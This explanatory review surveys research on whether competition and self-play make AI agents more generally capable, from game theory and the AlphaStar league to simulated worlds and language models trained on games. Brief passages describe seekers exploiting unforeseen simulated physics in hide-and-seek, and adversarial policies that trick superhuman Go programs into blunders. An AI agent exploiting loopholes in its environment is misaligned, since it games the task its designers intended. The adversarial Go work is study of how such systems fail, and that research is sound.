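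Even so, evolving general intelligence may take an enormous amount of computation. One estimate is that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer at the time of the estimate managed 10^16. Engineers could avoid much of this computation because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. For example, parasites and immune systems competed in arms races that kept producing new challenges, but this competition improved infection and immunity rather than reasoning.

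Competition among organisms is not sufficient by itself to produce general intelligence, since most competing species never developed it. Insects, for example, compete for food and mates as other animals do, and about 10^19 of them are alive today. Humans may now occupy the niche for a dominant tool-user and have kept other species out of it. This could explain why no second species has reached our level since, but not why none did in the hundreds of millions of years before us.

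Leibo and colleagues accept that rivalry alone is not enough, since they think cultural memory is also needed. The history of life cannot show whether rivalry is necessary, because every known lineage evolved among competitors. Every lineage also evolved under gravity, and nobody concludes from this that intelligence requires gravity. To find out what competition contributes, researchers need to train learners both with and without rivals.

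## When competition keeps producing new challenges and when it repeats itself

Competition can make players improve, but it can also make them cycle through the same strategies. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors keeps choosing rock and the other responds with paper. The first player switches to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors, and soon they are back where they started. Each switch was the right response to the opponent, but neither player has improved. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

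Chess is different, because a player who improves enough will beat almost everyone who used to win. Most games fall somewhere between these two.

### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate the two effects mathematically. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which gives agent v's result against agent w. The games are zero-sum, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating f and each result is simply the difference between two ratings:

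φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A game is *cyclic* if each agent's results against all the agents average to zero, so an agent that beats some agents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

Three agents, A, B and C, play each other, and each result is the share of games won minus the share lost. A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6, and C beats A by 0.2. An agent's rating is the average of its results, including a zero for playing itself.

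| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.133 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.133 |

If ratings alone determined the results, A would beat B by 0.133, B would beat C by 0.133, and A would beat C by 0.267. Subtracting these predictions from the real results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.467.

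Suppose a learner starts by playing like A and always trains to beat the latest version of itself. It switches to C, because only C beats A, although C has the lowest rating of the three. Then it learns to play like B, and then like A again.

Competition cannot repeat itself in a purely transitive game, because anything that raises an agent's rating improves its results against everyone. In principle, the agent could train against one fixed opponent forever, but a rival that keeps pace can make learning faster. In chess's Elo rating system, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve. A player who gains 100 points on an equal opponent goes from 50% to 64%, but the same gain takes a player who is already 800 points ahead only from 99.0% to 99.4%. A learner that has far outgrown its opponent therefore gets almost no signal about what to improve. Self-play solves this because the opponent improves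 along with the learner.

The split depends on which agents are in the table. Without C, the example would be purely transitive, and A would look better than B. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that seems inferior may belong to an undiscovered cycle. Ratings can also mislead when there are cycles. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) cites earlier work in which different rating systems gave vastly different results for the same table.

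### Training against the past

One remedy is to keep old copies of the learner as opponents, so it must keep beating them. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, does this systematically by having each player choose the best response to the opponent's *average* behaviour so far. If the opponent has played rock in 50% of games, paper in 30% and scissors in 20%, the best response is paper, which would have won half of those games and lost a fifth. The players' choices keep changing, but their averages move towards one third each of rock, paper and scissors. In any two-player zero-sum game, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

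*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapted fictitious play to games with many moves by having agents learn from sample games instead of calculating exact responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) gave each agent two neural networks. The first learns the best response to the other players' past behaviour, and the second imitates all of the agent's own past best responses to represent its average strategy.

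In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, the method came close to an equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. The agents needed a long memory of their own behaviour. When they kept only a recent window of it, this method diverged too.

Once players reach an equilibrium, they stop cycling through strategies, but they also stop giving each other new challenges. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent, so two such players have no reason to change. Competition produces new challenges only as long as some strategy can still beat the current mix of strategies and the learners can find it.

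### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, show that several of these methods are versions of one algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an "oracle" here is a training procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. The algorithm works as follows:

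1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of opponents.
4. Train a new policy to do well against that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the player's set and return to step 2.

The methods differ in their choice of mixture. Giving equal weight to all past policies produces fictitious play, while always choosing the newest one can lead to cycles. A third option is the equilibrium of the table. For agents A, B and C above, the equilibrium gives A and C a weight of three sevenths each and B one seventh. Despite its low rating, C gets as much weight as A because it is the only agent that beats A.

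The equilibrium version is guaranteed to solve any finite two-player zero-sum game if it computes exact best responses, but it may have to add every possible strategy first. This is practical in rock-paper-scissors, which has three strategies, but not in Go, which has far too many.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how well agents cope with unfamiliar players. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in separate runs, then swapped opponents between runs. The pairs' combined score fell by 34.2% on one map and by 71.7% on another, because the agents had adapted to the opponents they had trained with. Training with a faster approximation of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. In two other games, where the agents had little need to coordinate, swapping made almost no difference. Training against varied opponents can therefore improve generalisation to new players, at least within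 the same game.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out a drawback of responding to the equilibrium. Once a population contains versions of rock, paper and scissors, nothing can beat its equilibrium and training stalls, even if each version could still get better at exploiting weak opponents. Their alternative trains each agent in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or ties with, because teaching rock to cope with paper would make it more like scissors and reduce the population's variety.

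They tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a related game. Their method produced stronger populations than the alternatives for the same amount of training. But they warn that it can also produce many specialists, each with a trick that works on one opponent and no others. Such a population is diverse without being more generally skilled. (PSRO is still in use. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), large language models generate the policies.)

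### What the AlphaStar league added

The league that trained AlphaStar uses the same principle on a much larger scale. Playing all past opponents equally often wastes games on those a learner already beats, so Vinyals and colleagues introduced *prioritised* fictitious self-play. If x is the learner's chance of beating an opponent, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to a function of x. To concentrate on the hardest opponents, the function is (1 − x)^p, where a higher p makes the preference stronger. To favour opponents of similar ability, it is x(1 − x). With three opponents and p = 2, the shares of games would be:

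| Chance of winning | Equal shares | Hardest opponents | Similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

AlphaStar's main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past players, mostly the hardest ones to beat. The other 15% were against past exploiters and players the agents had forgotten how to beat. Whenever a frozen copy of a main exploiter joined the league, the exploiter itself restarted from its initial parameters, and league exploiters sometimes did the same. Restarting encouraged exploiters to find new weaknesses instead of getting better at exploiting old ones.

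In a smaller experiment without exploiters, the researchers compared ways of choosing opponents. They used an Elo rating to measure strength, and they measured forgetting by taking the lowest win rate against any past version and averaging it over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
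| Half current, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play learned quickly but forgot a lot. Fictitious self-play, which has the best theoretical guarantee, produced the weakest agent in the training time allowed. The mixture did best on both measures. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. This is good evidence that opponents that look for weaknesses make a player stronger. But every extra learner needs computation, and the comparison does not show what the same computation would have achieved used another way.

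### How much variety a game needs

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) ask how many different opponents a learner needs at each level of skill. They picture a game's strategies stacked by strength, with the width of the stack at each height showing how many strategies beat one another in cycles. For games that people enjoy, they expect the stack to be shaped like a spinning top, with few strategies that are almost perfect, few that lose to everyone, and a vast number of mediocre ones in between.

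The middle can be extremely wide. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. In the proof, every strategy has a number, which it signals by where it places its early stones. Once both players know each other's number, the one assigned to lose does so on purpose. Nobody would play Go this way, but the proof shows that there are enormously many ways to lose that would teach an opponent nothing useful.

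Their main result is easiest to see in a simplified game made of layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats the whole population. Suppose the lowest layer is rock, paper and scissors. A population of one can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. But if the population contains all three, a strategy that beats every member has to come from a higher layer.

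A population as large as its current layer is therefore enough to guarantee progress. Above the widest part of the spinning top, the layers shrink and fewer rivals are needed, so a learner with a good start, for instance from imitating people or searching ahead, can manage with less variety. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a similar result for games without such neat layers, where covering one group of comparable strategies guarantees that the next improvement belongs to a better group.

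To test the idea, they collected about 1,000 strategies for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, mostly by running search programs at different strengths. An algorithm then repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept returning to the same strategies. Larger ones became stronger but began to cycle before reaching the best strategy. Above a critical size, the population reached it in almost all the experiments. No population size helped in a purely cyclic game, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

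The algorithm's task was easier than a real learner's, though, because it could look up a better strategy in a table. A real learner has to discover one, and the proofs assume that it can. Czarnecki and colleagues also admit that there is no simple way to find the required population size without examining the whole game, at which point one could solve the game directly. Their work explains why variety matters, but it gives developers no practical way to work out how many rivals to train.

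It also doesn't show that the variety has to come from rivals. They say the same principle could justify training a single learner in diverse environments, which is close to what supporters of environment design propose.

### How coevolution fails

Coevolution, in which populations evolve in response to one another, can fail through forgetting, as in the AlphaStar comparison. Leibo and colleagues explain that once a new generation can no longer beat an old one, strategies that died out long ago become useful again and the sequence may repeat.

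Coevolution can also fail when one side becomes too strong for the other to learn from. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's league training with less computing power. Giving the exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days per round. With fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training went on. An exploiter that almost always loses learns little and exposes few weaknesses for its opponent to fix. DeepMind reduced this risk by letting main exploiters that won less than 20% of their games practise against the older versions of the main agents closest to their own level.

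A third danger is that rivals settle into stable but mediocre play. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft player that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better eventually, but the player will lose more games while it learns to use them. If its rivals also rely on ground units, competition does not push it to keep trying.

DeepMind addressed this problem mainly with human data. Agents started by imitating recorded games, and later received a penalty for straying too far from the way people play. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained with all the uses of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while one trained only by imitation reached 936. An agent trained without any human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. In this experiment, competition improved a player that already had a broad range of strategies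 but achieved very little without one, though a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

### Long progress in Go

AlphaZero shows that human data is not always necessary. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned only from self-play. According to Leibo and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard sequences of corner moves that Go players had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for new variations. AlphaZero's favourite chess openings also changed during training, and it learned to sacrifice pieces for a better position in ways that surprised people and have influenced professional play. Discarding old strategies apparently helped here because the programs had found better ones.

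Self-play worked so well in Go and chess partly because both games have a huge number of strategies, so a program takes a long time to run out of improvements. Both players also see the whole board, so they don't need to play at random to hide information, as poker players do. Some of AlphaZero's progress comes from learning to match its own search, not just from having a better opponent. On the spinning-top account, search also lets a program start at a higher skill level, where fewer styles beat one another in circles.

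Even Go isn't purely transitive. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found a cycle among versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen, and people have since beaten strong Go programs with unusual play. A program can improve through self-play for a long time and still have weaknesses that self-play never exposes.

### What the theory guarantees

The guarantees are narrower than the successes might suggest, because most apply only to two-player zero-sum games and assume that training can find a better response whenever one exists. Balduzzi and colleagues leave out unequal contests, such as predator against prey or a program that sets problems against one that solves them. The theory also does not cover the social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues expect to drive innovation within groups.

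More importantly for general intelligence, the theory defines agents only by their results in the game. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a strict form of behaviourism, in which an agent is what it can do against other agents. Suppose two Go programs get identical results against every opponent, but one has memorised a vast table of positions while the other has learned to plan in a way that would also help it schedule deliveries. In the theory they are the same agent, and nothing in the game would favour the planner. Competition can guarantee improvement at Go under the right conditions, but experiments are needed to show whether any of that skill transfers to other tasks.

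## Whether agents trained by competing in simulated worlds generalise

Researchers can test whether competition teaches skills that are useful elsewhere by giving a trained agent a task with no opponent and comparing its performance with that of an agent that trained without rivals. From 2017, teams at OpenAI and DeepMind ran several experiments like this in simulated physical worlds. Their agents learned without human data, so unlike language models, they could not have learned from the results of competition among humans.

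### Wrestlers in the wind

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes four contests between pairs of simulated bodies. In sumo, two humanoids with 17 powered joints tried to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. The winner earned 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. For roughly the first tenth of training, the agents also earned small rewards for basic skills such as standing, because a body that keeps falling over almost never wins by chance. After that, their reward depended only on the result of the contest. Some wrestlers learned to step aside when an opponent charged at them near the edge, and in a penalty shoot-out the kicker learned to feint.

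The researchers then put a sumo wrestler in the ring without an opponent and exposed it to simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. They compared it with a humanoid that had trained alone to walk. The table shows the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 500, that each lasted before falling or leaving the ring.

| Wind force | Trained at sumo | Trained alone to walk |
|---|---|---|
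| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted more than twice as long as the walker in the lighter winds, so a skill learned against an opponent transferred to a task without one. But the comparison favours the wrestler, because sumo trains a body to stay upright and inside a ring while something pushes it, whereas the walker had earned its reward for moving forwards. A fairer comparison would have used a humanoid that trained alone to stand while random forces shoved it. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the wrestler benefited from having an opponent or just from being pushed.

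The contests also produced narrow skills when the world stayed the same. Kickers that always found the ball in one place learned to kick it only from there. Bansal and colleagues increased the variation in positions gradually, because kickers that faced the full variation from the start did not learn to kick at all. Agents also adapted too closely to one opponent's habits. Humanoids trained in a pool of three became stronger wrestlers than those trained by self-play alone, though four-legged bodies gained little from the pool.

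### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) designed a hide-and-seek game in which one to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step, the hiders earn +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place, but they get no reward for doing so.

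Training went through six phases:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a shelter and jump in.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders began to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
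5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the shelter. The researchers had not foreseen that the simulated physics allowed this.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

This is a clear example of an autocurriculum, but all the agents shared one set of parameters, so there was no selection among models.

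The contest produced this sequence only in sufficiently varied worlds. Baker and colleagues kept the rules the same and reduced what changed from game to game:

| What varied between games | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|
| Team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls | Yes | 6 |
| Starting positions and walls | Yes | 6 |
| Team sizes, boxes and starting positions | No | 4 |
| Boxes and starting positions | No | 2 |
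| Nothing | No | 2 |

With one hider, one seeker and no walls, the same rivalry produced no new problems after two phases. The table shows that an arms race depends on the world around it, but it doesn't separate the effects of variety and complexity, because removing the walls also makes the world simpler. The third and fourth rows suggest that other agents matter too, because varying the team sizes raised the number of phases from two to four.

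### What hide-and-seek taught

Baker and colleagues then devised five tests for a single agent, using the same kinds of object as the game. They compared agents that had played hide-and-seek with agents that had trained alone on a curiosity reward and agents that had no earlier training. The curiosity reward was 0.1/√N for an agent's Nth visit to a similar situation, so it fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth. In four of the tests, the researchers trained every agent on the test itself. In the fifth, object counting, they froze the network and trained only a new output stage.

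| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
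| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slower to reach it |

The shelter result is surprising because these agents had already built shelters in a vast number of games, yet that experience did not help when they had to protect a cylinder instead of themselves. Agents from the first phase, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tests as agents from later phases. Only navigation and memory seemed to improve in later phases. On lock and return, agents from the sixth phase did 20% better than agents from the first. But on object counting, first-phase agents did extremely well and later agents lost the ability.

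Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be reused elsewhere. They attribute the gains instead to how the network had learned to represent what it observed. If so, six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy taught the agents to play the game well but gave them little general skill.

The curiosity-trained agents are also poor representatives of solitary training in general. They were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, whether or not there was anything useful to learn there. They moved boxes a lot when the researchers measured unfamiliarity by the boxes' positions alone, but much less when they measured it by everything an agent could observe. Competition has an advantage here, because hide-and-seek didn't require anyone to choose such a measure. But neither group of solitary agents trained on a series of goals matched to its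 ability, so the experiment doesn't compare competition with environment design.

### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used competitive selection among models in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents in parallel to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Teams of two tried to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, on maps that changed from game to game. The agents received only the screen image and the points they scored.

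The team used population-based training, in which weaker models copy the parameters and settings of stronger ones. The settings included how much reward an agent got for events such as picking up a flag, so the rewards evolved too. The translation models in the earlier work had competed only on a test score, whereas these agents were selected for beating one another.

A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players, on maps new to both sides. The agents reacted faster and aimed better, but they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. Two professional games testers then practised against one fixed pair of agents. On changing maps, the testers won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice. On a single complicated map, they were winning consistently after six hours, because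 they had learned to avoid the agents' usual routes.

The researchers also tested agents in fetch, a game without opponents in which two copies of an agent collect flags on unfamiliar maps.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Capture the flag by self-play, standard rewards | 9 |
| Capture the flag in a population, standard rewards | 14 |
| The same with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same with a network that works at two timescales | 37 |
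| The last network trained only on fetch | 44 |

The best agent trained against opponents in capture the flag scored 84% as much on fetch as an agent trained directly on it. This is a good result, but capture the flag includes fetching flags, so the agents had already practised most of the task.

The table also partly shows where the skill came from. Switching from self-play to a population added five flags, evolving the rewards added nine, and changing the network, which has nothing to do with competition, added fourteen. The switch to a population introduced more varied players and the replacement of weaker agents at the same time, so we can't tell which helped. None of these versions trained on just one map, so the table doesn't show how much the changing maps contributed either.

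### Many games in one world

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues moved from one game to an enormous family of games in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task in their simulated world, XLand, combines a generated landscape, a goal for each player and a choice of other players. The goals are built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Two players' goals may coincide, have little to do with each other or conflict completely, as when one player must see the other and the other must stay out of sight. Each player receives only its own goal.

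A program chose the training tasks to suit each agent. It accepted a task only if a player moving at random did badly on it and the agent reliably did better than that player but rarely scored highly. The agents trained in populations, where those that scored better across a separate set of tasks replaced those that scored worse. There were five generations, and each one after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which also joined the pool of other players.

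Of 11,746 generated test tasks, the final agent earned some reward on every one that a person could solve. It also coped with versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that were not in its training. It failed some hand-designed tasks. In one, it had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. No training landscape had contained a place it could not escape.

On a selection of these hand-designed tasks, the agent scored 39% of a generous upper limit without practice. Training it for 30 minutes on each task raised this to 77%, while a new agent trained for the same time reached only 9%. The agent's earlier training therefore helped it learn new tasks, at least in a world with the same objects and physics.

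Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each mattered. They measured the score that an agent reached or exceeded on 90% of the test tasks, so an agent that did well on only a narrow set of tasks scored low. Replacing the population with eight separately trained agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Choosing tasks at random, with everything else unchanged, lowered it by about 65%. Early in training, agents that had neither suitable tasks nor a reward for exploration learned nothing useful.

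These figures suggest that well-chosen tasks mattered more than selection among agents, but they don't measure the effect of competing against other players. Each XLand task includes the other players. As the agent improved, the program gave it stronger opponents and more competitive games, so choosing tasks at random also removed its well-matched opponents. None of the comparisons removed only the competitive games.

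Another of their experiments suggests that agents can improve at a contest without practising it. The researchers saved 13 versions of the final agent during training and had them play hide-and-seek against one another. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, and progress alternated between the two, as it would in an arms race. Yet hide-and-seek was not among the training games, and these versions had never played one another. The researchers think the agent picked up the relevant skills in other games, some of which also involved watching or avoiding another player.

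### The same world without rivals

AdA, the agent whose novelty levelled off after about a month, comes closer to the missing comparison. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules that the agent may have to discover. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, but its parameters stay fixed, so any improvement comes from what it has worked out during those attempts.

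One version of AdA trained entirely alone, with no opponents and no selection among a population. On more than 80% of unseen test tasks, it did better when it had more attempts. AdA and human players also attempted 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA improved about as quickly as the people did, though they complained of delays in the game that may have lowered their scores. AdA could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, which almost never came up in training.

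Another version trained on both solitary tasks and tasks where two players shared a goal. Neither version played a competitive game. Two copies of the second version learned to divide the work on tasks they had never seen.

The team also tested what made the solitary agent adaptable. Two automatic ways of choosing tasks, one of them the regret-based method of Jiang and colleagues, worked much better than picking tasks at random. Agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion (50,000 landscapes combined with 500,000 games) also did better on unseen tasks than agents limited to a pool of 200 million. Larger networks gained more from the bigger pool, probably because they are more prone to overfit a small one.

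AdA therefore shows that an agent can learn to adapt to unfamiliar tasks without rivals, if it has enough tasks and a program chooses them well. Of the experiments in simulated worlds, this is the best evidence against the view that generalisation requires competition. It doesn't show that competition wouldn't have helped, because nobody trained a competitive AdA with the same amount of compute. The team suggests that worlds with several agents may become important, because simple environments can limit the benefit of larger networks and other agents can keep adding complexity. AdA was also tested only in XLand, so the result applies to new combinations of familiar objects and rules.

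### Weak opponents that beat strong Go programs

Competition may not even prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents in the game it trained on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it. They did not play Go well, but won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

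Wang and colleagues found the same basic weakness in versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks. The program had learned to resist particular attackers, but not to avoid the underlying mistake in general.

A likely explanation is that self-play mostly gives a program practice against moves a strong player would make, leaving it unprepared for strange ones. Supporters of competition can fairly reply that the attackers were rivals too, and that it took a rival to expose the weakness. AlphaStar's league included exploiters to expose such weaknesses. However, the failed defence shows that finding a weakness and training against it may not be enough to remove it. The experiment also included no comparison with a strong Go program that learned without self-play, so the fault may lie partly in the networks these programs use.

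### Varied worlds or varied partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) used cooperative games to directly compare training in varied worlds with training with varied partners. They wanted agents that can work with a new partner straight away. Self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself, is poor preparation for this because the two copies settle on a convention, such as always passing on the left, and then have no reason to try another. The usual remedy is to train the agent with a population of different partners. Jha and colleagues instead kept self-play and varied the world.

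The first game was a simple one on a grid. Two players start on opposite sides and lose a point each step. They earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares, for a net gain of 2. A perfect pair takes 3 steps to get into position and collects points for the other 97, so it scores (97 × 2 − 3)/200, or 0.955 of what it would earn if it started on the squares.

Agents trained by self-play on one layout often failed with a new partner, even on that layout, because both might head for the same square. Agents trained with a population of partners did better on that layout but failed when the squares or starting points moved. Agents trained by self-play on many random layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on the original layout, although they had not trained on it. They also did well with new partners on 100 other layouts, and needed no more computing power than agents trained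 by self-play on one layout.

The researchers repeated the comparison in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare a meal together. Earlier studies had used at most five kitchens, but a new generator could produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 solvable ones. Each method trained its agents for 3 billion steps. When the agents cooked with people, those trained across many kitchens scored higher than those trained with a population of partners. Participants also rated them as better to work with than agents from any other method.

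In these games, varying the world prepared agents for strangers better than varying their partners did. This counts against the idea that an agent needs a population around it to become adaptable. But the populations consisted of partners, so the experiment didn't test the effect of varied rivals. Jha and colleagues note that self-play gives agents more varied experience in zero-sum games than in cooperative ones. They also cite research on zero-sum games in which the benefits of varied opponents and varied worlds depended on each other, and concentrating on only one could give worse results.

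## Whether language models gain from competing or from varied tasks

The agents in XLand and Overcooked learned everything from their simulated worlds, whereas a language model starts with broad skills from pretraining. Researchers can therefore test competition more narrowly, by checking whether a language model gets better at mathematics or logic when it plays games against itself, and whether it would improve as much by practising on problems without an opponent.

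### How a model plays both seats

In SPIRAL, the method that Liu and colleagues used to train a model on Kuhn poker, one model plays both sides of a text game. Each prompt describes the state of the game and specifies which player the model is. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. A program updates the game, and the model gets its next prompt as the other player. At the end, the program gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw.

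The training algorithm then follows a policy gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the expected reward:

∇J = E[Σ Aₚ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ, p, G)], summed over the turns of both players.

Here yₜ is everything the model wrote on turn t, sₜ is the state of game G at that point, and p is the player whose turn it was. π is the probability that the model would write yₜ. The advantage, Aₚ, measures how much better player p did than usual. A positive advantage makes everything that player wrote during the game more likely, including any poor moves it made before winning, and a negative advantage makes all of it less likely.

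To define "than usual", the algorithm keeps a baseline b for each player in each game:

Aₚ = Rₚ − b(G, p), where b(G, p) ← α · b(G, p) + (1 − α) · Rₚ.

Rₚ is the player's result, and the baseline is a running average of past results from the same seat. Subtracting the baseline matters because many games favour one side. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a draw gives the first player an advantage of −0.4 and the second +0.4. The algorithm therefore discourages the first player's moves and encourages the second player's. A win gives the first player an advantage of only 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the second.

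When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model soon stopped reasoning. Its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than the move itself, and its score on general reasoning tests fell. This comparison shows that self-play needs some baseline, but it does not show that each player position needs a separate one.

### What three small games achieved

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained each of five models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game, then tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

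| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

None of the games contains a mathematics problem, so this is real transfer. But the large gains are all in the first three rows, which show base models not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The last two models had already had such training, and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Other post-training might therefore have taught the base models much of what they learned from the games.

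Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent has to improve. Training against an opponent that moved at random collapsed. Against two fixed language models, the learner improved at first and then levelled off. Its win rate against one of them, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. A model trained by self-play kept winning 50–52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

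The researchers conclude that the model could exploit the habits of fixed opponents, while an improving opponent forced it to keep reasoning. This is good evidence that an opponent that improves with the learner is better than a fixed one. But a learner that wins 62.5% of its games still has both wins and losses to learn from, so it had not simply run out of challenge. The experiment also didn't include a series of ever-stronger fixed opponents, or solitary problems that became harder as the model improved. Either could have provided a growing challenge without a rival that learns.

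To find out what carried over from games to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for three habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model considered cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few of the problems involve chance. The model's use of case analysis and its mathematics scores both increased during training, but this doesn't prove that case analysis raised the scores.

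Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, which captured about nine tenths of the gain from training on all three games. Kuhn poker has three cards and very few possible bets, so it cannot supply a long sequence of new challenges. The model probably gained more from practice at writing out its reasoning and having a program score the result than from competing against increasingly strong versions of itself.

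### More games, and a comparison with problems that are not games

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of games and added the most useful comparison so far with training that uses no games. It started from SPIRAL's three games and used a language model to design new ones of the same general kinds: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources.

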